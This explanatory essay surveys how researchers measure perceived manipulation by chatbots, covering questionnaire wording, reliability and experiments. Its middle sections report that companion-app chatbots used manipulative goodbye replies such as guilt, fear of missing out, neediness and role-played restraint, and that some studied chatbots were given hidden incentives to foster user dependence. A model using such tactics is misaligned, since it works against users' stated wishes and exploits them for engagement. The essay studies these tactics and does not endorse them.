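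In *Competing with big business*, an experiment on support for alcohol and sugary drink policies, the items were about drinks companies rather than the message. Participants who had seen a message in favour of such policies rated whether the companies would "try to manipulate my thoughts", tell them what to think, make up their minds for them and pressure them. Alpha was .95 for soft drinks and .96 for alcohol. Some of the messages were meant to put people on guard against the industry, so a high score could mean that a message had worked, whereas in most other studies a high threat score counts against the message.

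The scores also vary with whether people already agree with the message. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* looked at campaigns for opt-out organ donation, a system that presumes people's consent unless they register an objection. People who planned to opt out, or who were unsure, reported a greater threat to their freedom than people who planned to register as donors or let their consent be presumed. Group differences accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in threat scores and about 11 per cent in anger. Because people chose their own groups, the study can't show that disagreement caused the feeling. Some may have planned to opt out because they already resented being told what to do. Either way, a researcher who compares the threat scores of two messages needs to know whether each audience already agreed with its message.

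### Whether noticing leads to refusal

People who know that someone is trying to sell them something generally think less of the offer and are less likely to buy. Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) examined this relationship in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies). *Cruise Through When People Suspect Selling* (2022), a blog post for sellers that summarises their work, says that the meta-analysis covered 171 data sets and that persuasion knowledge cuts the persuasiveness of advertising in half. The post doesn't explain how "half" was calculated, so the figure is best taken as a sign that the effect is substantial.

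According to the same summary, the effect was larger when people saw a pitch as personalised, when the product was unfamiliar and when they would have to use the product before they could judge it. It was also larger among adults than among children and teenagers, and larger in the United States than in the other countries. It was weaker when people were highly involved in the decision. The result for personalised pitches could matter for chatbots, which fit their replies to the user. For the woman with the doctor's chatbot, personalisation would suggest a larger effect, but her deep involvement in a decision about her own health would suggest a smaller one.

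An overall effect of persuasion knowledge doesn't show whether people buy less because they noticed the selling or because they disapproved of it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to an answer. It combines 57 data sets from studies of disclosures, which are notices such as "This program contains product placement". On average, the notices helped people recognise advertising and understand its intent, but also made them more resistant and lowered their opinion of the brand.

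The analysis then examined how the notice affected people's memory and opinion of the brand. Recognising that something was advertising improved only their memory, while understanding its persuasive intent affected only their opinion. So a notice can help viewers spot the advertising, and even remember the brand better, without turning them against it.

The contrast is probably less clear than it looks. Eisend and colleagues sorted many different measures into a few categories and counted "suspicion of ulterior motive" as a form of understanding. A person who suspects an ulterior motive has usually begun to object, so understanding, as they categorized it, may have affected opinions partly because it already included some disapproval. The experiments also varied only whether people saw a notice, so the links between recognition, understanding and opinion rest on correlations. Disliking the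 brand could also have made people more ready to see an intent behind the content.

Evidence suggests that noticing persuasion can lead people to object to it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes an experiment in which people who had been warned that a message would try to persuade them experienced reactance and argued against the message more than people who had not been warned. It adds that awareness of persuasive intent often arouses reactance. Because this happens often but not always, measuring awareness and reactance separately lets researchers find out when one leads to the other.

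The link between noticing persuasion and objecting to it may be weak with chatbots. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model as a Determinant of Trust in Chatbot Adoption* (2023), a thesis based on an online experiment with 134 people, found no relationship between persuasion knowledge and trust in chatbots, but a strong one between trust and what people knew about the persuader. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result would make sense if people who know how persuasion works trust or distrust a chatbot depending on who they think is behind it.

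### One user's scores

After a week, the woman with the health chatbot fills in all of these scales. The scores below are invented. Each runs from 1 to 7, reversed where necessary so that a higher number means more of what the scale is named after.

| Scale | What it asks her | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion knowledge as a trait | Whether she generally sees through sales tactics | 5 |
| Scepticism as a trait | Whether she generally disbelieves advertising | 5 |
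| Recognition | Whether the chatbot was trying to persuade her to exercise | 7 |
| Critical evaluation | Whether its way of doing so was dishonest or unacceptable | 1 |
| Threat to freedom | Whether it threatened her freedom, decided for her, manipulated her or pressured her | 2 |
| **Average** | | **4** |

Her threat score is 2 rather than 1 because the chatbot mentioned the lunchtime walk three times in one day. She gives the chatbot a 4 for pressure, a 2 for manipulation and a 1 for each of the other two items. The organ donation study suggests that the same three reminders might have bothered her much more if she had been determined not to exercise.

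She is certain that the chatbot was trying to persuade her and equally certain that she approves, but her average of 4 is the midpoint of the scale and looks like the score of someone who is mildly suspicious or has no firm opinion. A man whose health chatbot never states its aim might half suspect that a chain of gyms is behind it, feel slightly uneasy and answer 4 to everything. His average would also be 4, although he and the woman agree about almost nothing. Leaving out the two traits would lower her average to 3.3 and leave his at 4, which might suggest that he was more aware of being persuaded than she was.

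Reversing one of the scores wouldn't solve this, because people can both notice persuasion and approve of it, as she does, or do neither.

Averaging can also hide the effect of an experiment. Suppose a researcher tells the man that his chatbot comes from the public health service and is meant only to get him walking. His recognition score rises from 4 to 7 because he now knows its purpose, and his critical evaluation score falls from 4 to 1 because he doesn't object to that purpose. The average stays at 4. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the information had made no difference, even though it changed both scores by half the length of the scale.

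A scale that mixes recognition and evaluation can still have an acceptable Cronbach's alpha. Suppose it has three items on each, items on the same topic correlate at .70, and recognition and evaluation are unrelated. Of the 15 pairs of items, 6 have a correlation of .70 and 9 have a correlation of zero, so the average is .28. If the six items have equal variance, alpha is .70, which many researchers accept. Factor analysis would separate the two groups of items here, but only because some participants, like the woman with the health chatbot, notice the persuasion without objecting to it. Researchers also need to ask about recognition and manipulation in separate questions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

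## Rewording the questions for a chatbot

Campbell's respondents knew roughly who "the advertiser" was, namely the company that had paid for the advertisement. A chatbot is harder to trace to one party. Suppose the sports shop that sold the man his running shoes rents its chatbot from a software firm, and the firm runs it on a language model from a third company. The shop wanted to sell more, the firm's designer turned that goal into an instruction, and the model produced the remark that two pairs remained in his size. If the customer agrees that "it tried to manipulate me", he may be blaming any of these companies, or only the chatbot.

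### Chatbot, maker or client

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants to rate separate statements about the chatbot and its client. The statement about the conversation partner, which used the words "tried to manipulate", averaged 2.80. "This campaign approach feels manipulative", which participants rated after a reminder that the conversation was outreach for a campaign, averaged 3.19. The difference could mean that people blamed the campaign slightly more than the chatbot, but it could also come from the verbs. Somebody who thinks that software cannot attempt anything could reject "tried to manipulate" and accept "feels manipulative" without blaming the campaign at all.

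In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked a chatbot for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. Some chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot, and others had a benign one. The paper describes the harmful incentives as serving the system's owner, but in its question the incentive belongs to the "conversational partner". A user who trusts the chatbot but suspects its owner therefore has to decide whether the owner counts as part of the partner.

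*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. In one experiment, participants imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. They saw its logo and read a two-line exchange in which the user says he is leaving and the chatbot replies. They rated how manipulative the reply was, whether the company was liable, and whether it deserved to be sued.

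De Freitas and colleagues measured legal liability with these last two questions, but Cronbach's alpha was only .28 (a correlation of about .16 if the items have equal variance), so they analysed the questions separately. Among people who had read a neutral reply ("Okay. That's all for now"), the average rating was 58 for liability and 17 for deserving to be sued, on a scale with a midpoint of 50. Perhaps people think a company is responsible for whatever its chatbot writes, even when it is unobjectionable. If so, a question about the company's responsibility is a poor substitute for a question about what the chatbot did.

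The choice of noun can also depend on the topic. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger used "chatbot" in their German questionnaire for questions about a conversation partner, such as whether it was friendly or seemed objective. They used "AI system" for questions about a provider of scientific information, such as whether people trusted it. None of their questions concerns manipulation, but one trust item states that AI systems that answer scientific questions convey false or misleading information. People can agree with that item whatever they believe about the intentions of software.

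### Respondents who doubt that software has intentions

Such a person might respond to "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" by choosing 1, because a program cannot try to do anything, or 4, to indicate that the statement doesn't apply. Or he might take "conversation partner" to mean the people behind the program and rate them instead. At least 98 per cent of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants in every group knew that they had talked with an AI chatbot, so this doubt could have occurred to nearly all of them. If it did, some chose 1 because they found the chatbot fair, and others because they thought fairness doesn't apply to a program.

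This can make an experiment understate a real effect or show a false one. Suppose that 30 per cent of users think software has no intentions and always choose 1, while the others average 4. The overall average is 3.1. If a pushier chatbot raises the others to 5, the overall average becomes 3.8, and the researcher sees an increase of 0.7 instead of 1. Suppose instead that the chatbot is no pushier but has a name, a face and a chatty manner, so that only 10 per cent of users still think it has no intentions. The average rises from 3.1 to 3.7, although nobody has become more critical of how the chatbot persuades.

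In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) let sceptics answer that the chatbot had no motive. The researchers told participants that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Participants then talked with it about mental health. The chatbot ran on either GPT-3, an early large language model, or ELIZA. Afterwards, participants chose what they themselves thought its motive was: "No motive", "Caring motives", "Manipulative/malicious motives" or "Other".

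People can honestly answer "No motive" either because they think software cannot have motives or because they think it can but this chatbot had none. A follow-up question, "Why do you think the agent had that motive?", may separate the two groups, although it must puzzle people who have just said that there was no motive. The fixed answers also don't distinguish a faint suspicion from certainty, and a user who believes the chatbot was secretly steering her towards something good for her would want to choose both "caring" and "manipulative".

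### The wordings side by side

The table shows what each study asked. None of them used all six of Campbell's items.

| Study | Wording | Subject of the question | Items | Answers | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me." | Chatbot | 1 | 1–7 | none (single item) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "I feel deceived by my conversation partner." | Chatbot | 1 | 1–7 | none (single item) |
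| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Persuasion knowledge, e.g. "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy." | Chatbot | 3 | 1–7 | .86 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Acceptability, including "This campaign approach feels manipulative." | Campaign | 3 | 1–7 | .80 |
| Shen and colleagues | How manipulative the partner was, meaning that it had "a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards" | Chatbot | 1 | 1–7 | none (single item) |
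| De Freitas and colleagues | Perceived emotional manipulation (wording in the online appendix) | Reply from a companion chatbot | 2 | Scale with midpoint 50 | above .83 |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | "what do you think the motive of the agent was?" | Chatbot | 1 | Four categories | none (single item) |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Trust, e.g. "I am distrustful of scientific information from AI systems" (translated); nothing on manipulation | AI systems that provide scientific information | 6 | 1–7 | not listed with the items |

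### What one sentence can carry

Several of these measures consist of a single question, so researchers cannot average answers across questions to reduce random error. Figures from De Freitas and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much this matters. An alpha of .83 for two items implies that they correlate at about .71, which is also the approximate reliability of either item alone. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If perceived manipulation had a true correlation of .50 with a perfectly measured outcome, a researcher would expect to find about .46 with both items and .42 with one.

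That loss is modest if the single questions in other studies are about as reliable, and a sample of 1,500 can easily make up for it. A more serious weakness is that the measure depends entirely on how people read one sentence. If many of them misread it in the same way, no other item will reveal the mistake.

The word most open to different readings is "manipulate", which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr left undefined. One user may apply it to any persuader who conceals a goal, while another may keep it for lies and emotional pressure. They had instructed their chatbot to hide its goal and to argue from evidence rather than emotion. Two users who knew this could therefore agree on what the chatbot did and still choose different ratings, such as 6 and 2.

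Shen and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by defining a manipulative partner in the question as one that had a hidden incentive and was pushing the user towards it. With this definition, more people will be answering the same question, but that question is narrower than the researchers' own account of manipulation, which includes tactics such as guilt and shame and doesn't require every case to have every feature. For example, a chatbot might openly tell a user that hesitating proves she isn't serious about her career. She may find this highly manipulative without suspecting any hidden incentive. She would then have reason to choose a high number based on the main part of the question, but a low one based on the explanation in brackets.

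The definition also makes the question more about recognising a hidden aim than disapproving of it. A user who correctly guesses that the chatbot secretly aims to improve her health ought to give a high rating, even if she is delighted. Shen and colleagues can partly detect such cases because they also asked whether the partner had good intentions and whether it was pushing the user towards a harmful or a beneficial decision. At the end, they revealed the incentive and asked whether it was morally wrong. A researcher who copies only the question about manipulation won't have these other answers to help interpret the ratings.

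### Suspicion that comes from the question

A question that mentions a "hidden incentive" gives someone who enjoyed talking to a chatbot a new reason to wonder about its motives. The question may remind her of a doubt she had during the chat or create one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's memory checks give some idea of how far people go along with a suggestion. Among participants who saw no label identifying the chatbot as an AI, 29.5 per cent later reported seeing one. But among those who saw only the AI label, just 1.4 per cent also reported seeing a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent. People probably misremembered the AI label more easily because they already knew they were talking to an AI. By analogy, a question about manipulation may most affect users who were already half suspicious. However, these questions tested memory, and a feeling may be easier to suggest than a notice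 on a screen.

In a randomised experiment, every group answers the same question, so any suspicion the question creates should be similar across groups unless some groups are more receptive to it. The difference between groups is therefore more reliable than the level of agreement in any one group. If 30 per cent of users agree that a chatbot tried to manipulate them, 30 per cent would not necessarily have thought so without being asked.

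It helps to ask an open question before any question that mentions manipulation. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked participants to describe their overall experience before asking about motives, and Shen and colleagues asked whether people's views had shifted and what had influenced them before asking for ratings of the conversational partner. A researcher can count how many people bring up manipulation in their answers. The count will be too low, since people don't write down everything they noticed, but it will include only people who brought up manipulation before the questionnaire used the word.

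De Freitas and colleagues randomised the order of their questions, so some participants considered whether to sue the company before they rated the manipulation. This prevents a single order from influencing every answer and lets researchers check whether asking the legal questions first raised the manipulation ratings.

### Comparing a human with a machine

"Conversation partner" fits a person as well as a program, so a researcher could put Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statement to people who had talked with a human canvasser and compare the averages. But the comparison is valid only if a score of 4 means the same thing in both groups. With a human, "tried to manipulate me" may suggest spite or greed, while with a chatbot it may suggest only that the software was built to sell. The chatbot could then get a lower score for the same conduct.

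The questionnaire needs what psychologists call measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying opinion give the same answers to the items, whichever group they belong to. Testing this takes several items. For example, a researcher could show everyone the same transcript, tell half of them that a person wrote the seller's lines and the other half that a chatbot did, and use all six of Campbell's items. If the answers on fairness were the same in both groups but the answers on trying to manipulate were lower for the chatbot, the total would be lower too. That would mean people were less willing to say that the chatbot tried to manipulate, rather than that they minded its behaviour less. None of the studies in the table compares a chatbot with a human in this way.

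### The Delft measure

Researchers can rely less on the word "manipulate" if they know which more specific judgements go with it. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, Dekker (2024) looked for these judgements in people's reactions to public campaigns. Dekker took four candidates from the philosophical and psychological literature: that the persuader bypasses people's reason, acts covertly, uses trickery, or is indifferent to whether people have reasons for doing what it wants.

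Turning these ideas into questions was difficult. In a pre-test, 12 people read a letter in which a Dutch ministry invited them to use less electricity in the evening and mentioned that more than 40 per cent of nearby households already took part. Only one thought the letter used manipulation. The first participants struggled to tell the questions apart, and some questions were too hard, such as "To what extent does the government exceed norms in this message?" Dekker also suspected that people avoided the word "manipulation" because it sounds like an accusation, and added a question about whether the message guided behaviour.

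The main experiment had simpler questions and 100 participants. Dekker no longer asked them to imagine receiving the message. They read about a campaign that used a poster to ask owners of solar panels to do their laundry when the sun shines, as their neighbours do. The description explained that the makers were using people's tendency to copy others like themselves. In the description, the sender was either the government or a fictional energy company, and the campaign either explained its purpose (to reduce the load on the power grid) or gave no explanation.

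People who thought the campaign bypassed reason, or that its makers were indifferent, also rated it as more manipulative. Perceived trickery and covertness did not predict the rating, but participants often mentioned elements of both when Dekker asked them to define manipulation in their own words.

The description may explain part of this contradiction, because everyone learned from it how the poster worked, and a trick is less deceptive once it has been explained. The sample was also small. A study with 100 people has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .28, so it could easily miss a weaker one. The result for bypassing reason is also somewhat uncertain, because that measure had only two items and Dekker questions its validity.

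The result for indifference is harder to interpret. Leaving out the campaign's reasons made its makers seem more indifferent and more covert, but did not make the campaign seem more manipulative. If indifference causes people to perceive manipulation, the ratings should have risen at least slightly, but the experiment may have been too small to detect the rise. If leaving out the reasons raises perceived indifference by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of indifference raises perceived manipulation by 0.3 standard deviations, the expected rise is 0.15 standard deviations. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.20, so the experiment would probably not detect a rise that small. Even so, Dekker's advice that campaigns without reasons are likely to come across as manipulative still rests on a correlation, and the experiment that varied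 the reasons does not confirm it.

The separate judgements are worth keeping for chatbots, but some need rewording. "The chatbot did not care whether I had good reasons" would again raise the doubt about whether software has a mind. "The chatbot did not explain why I should follow its advice" has much of the same meaning but describes only what the chatbot wrote.

The four judgements may not have the same relative weight for chatbots, because reading about a poster is very different from being the person a chatbot is trying to persuade. If they did, users of a chatbot like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which gives plenty of reasons and hides its goal, would see no bypassing of reason and no indifference. They would tend to rate it as hardly manipulative, whatever they thought about its secrecy. Researchers interested in concealment should therefore ask about it directly rather than rely on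 the overall rating.

### Rewording two of Campbell's items

To adapt two of Campbell's items for customers of the sports shop's chatbot, a researcher would need to change more than the nouns in each.

The item on acceptability reads, "The way this ad tries to persuade people seems acceptable to me." A customer who thinks the chatbot only gave him information cannot easily answer, because the sentence assumes an attempt to persuade. A better version is "The way the chatbot recommended shoes to me was acceptable." He and a more suspicious customer can agree that the chatbot recommended shoes. "People" becomes "me" because nobody else received these replies. Replacing "tries to persuade" with "talked" would have been even more neutral, but customers might then have rated the chatbot's spelling or jokes.

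The other item is "The advertiser tried to manipulate the audience in ways that I don't like." The researcher can drop the last six words, because the item on acceptability already covers approval. That leaves the question of who did the trying, which takes two statements:

- "The chatbot talked to me in a manipulative way."
- "The shop wanted the chatbot to manipulate customers."

The statement about the chatbot describes its conduct, so customers can agree with it even if they think software has no intentions. The statement about the shop can be about intent because the shop's staff do have intentions. This second statement needs a "don't know" option next to the seven-point scale, because most customers don't know what the shop asked for. The researcher leaves "manipulative" undefined to learn when customers themselves would use the word, and adds an open question about why they chose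 their answer. The item on acceptability comes first, before the word "manipulative" appears.

Suppose a customer believes that software cannot intend anything and regards the remark about the last two pairs as a trick that the shop ordered. If the researcher had only replaced "the advertiser" with "the chatbot", this customer might have chosen 1. With the new wording, he can give 2 for acceptability, 6 for the chatbot's manner and 6 for the shop. Another customer is just as annoyed but thinks the model generated the remark without instructions from the shop, so she answers 2, 6 and 2. They rate the chatbot identically, and only the last answer shows that they disagree about the shop.

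The three statements are no longer Campbell's scale, so the researcher can't cite the .88 from Jansen's study as evidence of their reliability. Averaging them also makes little sense, because the statement about the shop is meant to pick up differences that an average would hide. Before using the statements, the researcher should ask a dozen customers to explain in their own words what each one means. Dekker's pre-test was no larger and still showed which questions people could not answer.

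## How ratings respond to what the chatbot says

If a chatbot starts using guilt or pressure, users' ratings of how manipulative it is should rise. To test this, researchers need at least two versions of the same exchange, and they must decide which one is manipulative without asking the users. De Freitas and colleagues did this with replies from real companion apps. They labelled the replies themselves, then asked members of the public to rate some of those they had labelled manipulative.

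### An audit of goodbyes

The replies all came just after a user had said goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, an app for mental well-being. Goodbyes make the coders' work easier because the user has just said what he wants. A companion chatbot that then tries to keep him talking is plainly working against his stated wish, whereas coders have to guess whether a customer wanted to hear about the more expensive shoes that the sports shop's chatbot mentioned.

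In the audit, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user on six companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers saved the chatbot's next reply, collecting 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read the replies, settled on six tactics and labelled each reply accordingly. A reply could make the user feel he was leaving too soon (premature exit), hold out something he would miss by leaving (fear of missing out), or imply that his leaving would hurt the chatbot (emotional neglect). It could also press him with questions, suggest that he needed the chatbot's permission to leave, or carry on as though he hadn't said goodbye.

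Five of the apps produced 374 such replies out of 1,000, or 37.4 per cent. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, 26.5 per cent for Character.ai and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The coders found no manipulation in Flourish's replies, and including that app would lower the overall rate to 31.2 per cent.

The coders agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha between .91 and 1 for each app. At Chai's rate of manipulative replies, an alpha of .91 means they disagreed on roughly 4 replies in 200. But they had drawn up the categories themselves after reading the replies, so the alpha shows only that two people who share an idea of manipulation can apply it consistently. Other people might classify the replies differently. The most common label, premature exit, went to 128 replies and covers remarks such as "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might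 also say to a guest. Without that category, at least 246 replies would still count as manipulative, about a quarter of the total.

The labels also don't reflect what the user wanted from the chat. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. A user who chooses to chat with a jealous vampire may enjoy it when the character refuses to let him go.

### How the public rated the replies

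The ratings come from the experiment with the fictional company Companiona, in which participants read a two-line exchange rather than chatting with a bot themselves. The researchers ran it in June 2025 with 1,137 American adults from a nationally representative sample. Each participant saw either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They rated the manipulation, the reply's politeness and tone, and how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. They also answered the two legal questions.

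Participants rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than the neutral one (p < .001 for each). The paper shows the average ratings as bars in a chart, but the p-values imply a minimum size for the differences. With about 190 people per reply, a difference has to be at least 0.34 standard deviations, a modest effect, to reach p < .001. That would be about ten points on the 100-point scale if the manipulation ratings varied as much as the study's other ratings did.

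De Freitas and colleagues made this comparison to check that their replies came across as manipulative. That is reasonable, but nobody can use the public's ratings to confirm the coders' labels and then use those labels to confirm that the public is good at spotting manipulation. The comparison shows only that the ratings and labels agree, on average, about these five replies. It also can't show that ratings rise with the amount of manipulation, because the coders recorded which tactics were present but didn't rank them by severity. Testing that would require presenting one tactic at several strengths, as Coulter and Pinto did with guilt in advertisements.

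The replies had quite different effects. The table gives average ratings on the 100-point scale and, in brackets, their difference from the neutral reply in standard deviations (*d*). The last column comes from an earlier experiment in which people actually chatted and could continue after the goodbye. The neutral reply in that experiment was friendlier.

| Tactic | Reply to the goodbye | Intention to quit | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued | Further messages in the live chat |
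|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Okay. That's all for now" | 46 | 58 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 43 (−0.09) | 64 (0.16) | 17 (0.02) | 3.6 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 48 (0.08) | 66 (0.23) | 16 (−0.02) | 1.0 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?", followed by a complaint that the user hasn't answered | 60 (0.49) | 61 (0.08) | 20 (0.15) | 1.5 |
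| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 70 (0.80) | 76 (0.56) | 31 (0.52) | 0.9 |
| Restraint | The chatbot acts out grabbing the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 74 (0.96) | 76 (0.55) | 37 (0.71) | 1.6 |

Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app and to blame the company. Pressure to respond made them more inclined to quit but had no clear effect on perceived liability. Fear of missing out and premature exit scored little above the neutral reply on anything except manipulation. Premature exit raised perceived liability slightly (p = .029), but the researchers made 20 such comparisons, so a single result at that level could easily be due to chance. The reply people read accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in intention to quit and 4 per cent in perceived liability.

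Perceived manipulation was linked to these consequences beyond what rudeness explained. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a reply's effect on one rating runs through another rating. Perceived manipulation helped explain the results for every reply and every outcome. Neither politeness nor tone consistently helped explain whether people thought the company deserved to be sued. But tone mattered about as much as perceived manipulation for quitting after the restraint and pressure replies.

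This is useful evidence that people who call a chatbot manipulative don't just mean it was rude. It is still correlational, because the researchers assigned the replies but not people's opinions of them. Someone who disliked a reply for another reason, perhaps because they find the idea of an artificial girlfriend distasteful, may have rated it worse on everything, including manipulation.

### The reply that kept people longest

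Appeals to the fear of missing out kept people chatting longest and did the company the least harm. In the live experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4, picked one of three goodbyes, and got one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. On average they stayed for 16 seconds after the neutral reply and 98 seconds after the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which the chatbot promised "one more thing". Curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the extra time. A further experiment with 1,160 people found about the same effect after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic doesn't seem to depend on long acquaintance.

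In a podcast by Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by this tactic. His experiments support a weaker claim. People who read the reply found it more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't think it was a reason to quit the app or sue its maker. Like the woman with the health chatbot, they noticed the manipulation without objecting to it.

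The people who chatted may have been less alert than the readers, since they were mid-conversation and had no reason to examine any one line. That experiment can't settle the matter, because its questionnaire covered anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment but not manipulation. The indirect evidence is mixed. Anger helped to explain the extra messages that people sent after all five manipulative replies, including this one, which suggests that some of them felt pushed. But few of them said so in their messages. Two of the researchers coded 250 conversations in which the user had sent at least one more message, 50 for each tactic. They found a negative reaction in 33 per cent of the restraint conversations ("Are you threatening me?"), 21 per cent of the emotional neglect conversations and only 4 per cent of those with fear of missing out. Everyone in the last group showed curiosity, although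 there is little else to write in reply to a chatbot that has just promised one more thing.

The fear-of-missing-out reply seemed more manipulative than the neutral one but left people's intention to quit roughly unchanged, most likely because two effects cancelled out. Average intention to quit was 2.7 points lower after the fear-of-missing-out reply. If the extra suspicion alone would have raised it by 6 points, something else about the reply must have lowered it by nearly 9. The reply is friendly and slightly intriguing, and people may like an app that talks to them this way.

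The two mildest tactics, fear of missing out and premature exit, were no worse for the company than the neutral reply, but that may be partly because the neutral reply was a little cold. The researchers chose "Okay. That's all for now", which is curt for a companion, because it was less positive than the live experiment's "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." Compared with that warmer reply, the two tactics might well have done the company some harm.

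In an April 2026 talk summary, De Freitas and colleagues reported that perceiving manipulative intent suppresses the engagement that comes from curiosity. They describe this as a cognitive defence. If they are right, some users recognise that the promise of one more thing is manipulative and are less likely to wait for it. Rüger, Janssen and colleagues compared types of nudge, meaning small changes in how someone presents a choice, in an experiment on chatbots that encourage sustainable behaviour. They identified perceived manipulation as a key mechanism in how well the nudges worked. A rating of felt manipulation may therefore help to predict what people do next, even when it doesn't predict whether they will complain.

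### Blunt tactics and quiet ones

People rated openly coercive or needy replies harshly, but mostly did not object to subtler ones. Research outside chatbots suggests that people understand the word "manipulation" in the same way. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) had 164 people in the UK rate 42 conversational techniques, such as guilt-tripping or humour. Participants rated how hidden each technique was, how much choice it left the other person, how well it would work, how harmful it was, and how persuasive, manipulative or coercive they found it.

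Muir and colleagues found that people saw overt, harmful techniques as manipulative or coercive, and covert, fairly harmless ones as merely persuasive. They had predicted that people would see the most hidden techniques as manipulative or coercive, because many philosophers treat concealment as the mark of manipulation. They point out that even friendliness can get past a person's defences and hide the speaker's aims.

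These participants judged techniques that people use on one another, so the result may not fully apply to chatbots. But it fits the companion apps well enough to suggest how a company could use the ratings. Suppose the maker of a companion app surveys its users every month and tells its designers to lower the manipulation score. The designers replace "I exist solely for you" with a promise to show the user a selfie. If the new line works like the one in the experiment, complaints will fall and people will stay longer, even though the coders would have labelled both lines manipulative.

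It is unclear how far these results apply to a whole tactic, because the experiments tested only one reply for each. The audit had found 58 replies that used fear of missing out, and readers might think much worse of some versions, such as a chatbot hinting at a secret about the user's friend. The replies also differed in ways unrelated to the categories. For example, only the restraint reply included a physical gesture, but a chatbot could also tell users in quite formal language that they need its permission to leave. A better experiment would test perhaps ten replies for each tactic, so that its results didn't depend on the wording of a single reply.

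### What averages by tactic leave out

Everyone who read a given reply in the June experiment read the same words, so any spread in their ratings came from the readers. The spread was large. Picking points at random on a 100-point scale would give a standard deviation of about 29, but the standard deviation was 32 for intention to quit after the fear-of-missing-out reply and 35 for the company's liability. Muir and colleagues also found that people differed widely in how they saw the same technique.

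The comparison between coders and the public rests entirely on averages, which don't show how many people agreed with the coders. Suppose the fear-of-missing-out reply had averaged 45 for manipulation and the neutral reply 30. Everyone who read the first reply might have rated it close to 45, in which case hardly anyone put it above the midpoint or clearly agreed with the coders. Or half might have rated it 10 and the other half 80, in which case half agreed with the coders and half saw nothing wrong. With enough people, the difference between the two replies would be highly statistically significant in either case.

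Ratings can overlap a great deal between groups even when the difference is statistically significant. If ratings follow a normal distribution, then at the minimum difference of 0.34 standard deviations, someone who read the manipulative reply would give a higher rating than someone who read the neutral one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The true differences may be much larger, particularly for restraint, but even the study's largest effect on intention to quit (*d* = 0.96) corresponds to only 75 per cent.

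No participant rated more than one reply, so the experiment can't show how many people would tell a manipulative goodbye from a neutral one if they saw both, or whether the people who object to neediness also object to force. It also can't show whether a user and a coder would agree about a conversation they had both gone through line by line. That would require user ratings and coder labels for the same transcripts.

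Some researchers now collect reactions to individual messages instead of one overall judgement at the end. In the experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), researchers plant manipulative messages in a live conversation between a person and a chatbot, and the person can click a flag on any message that seems manipulative. The researchers separately record whether people make the decision the chatbot steers them towards, and afterwards ask whether they were aware of any manipulation. Someone who flags a planted message and then does what the chatbot suggests would count as having noticed the manipulation without resisting it. An average rating for the whole tactic would not show this.

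## When only the user's information changes

The companion apps' goodbyes differed in wording, so people who rated them differently were reacting to different texts. Researchers can also keep the chatbot the same and change only what users know about it. If the ratings still change, they partly reflect something outside the conversation.

### Two notices about one chatbot

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The researchers wanted to find out whether knowing this makes any difference, or whether people also need to know what the system is trying to do.

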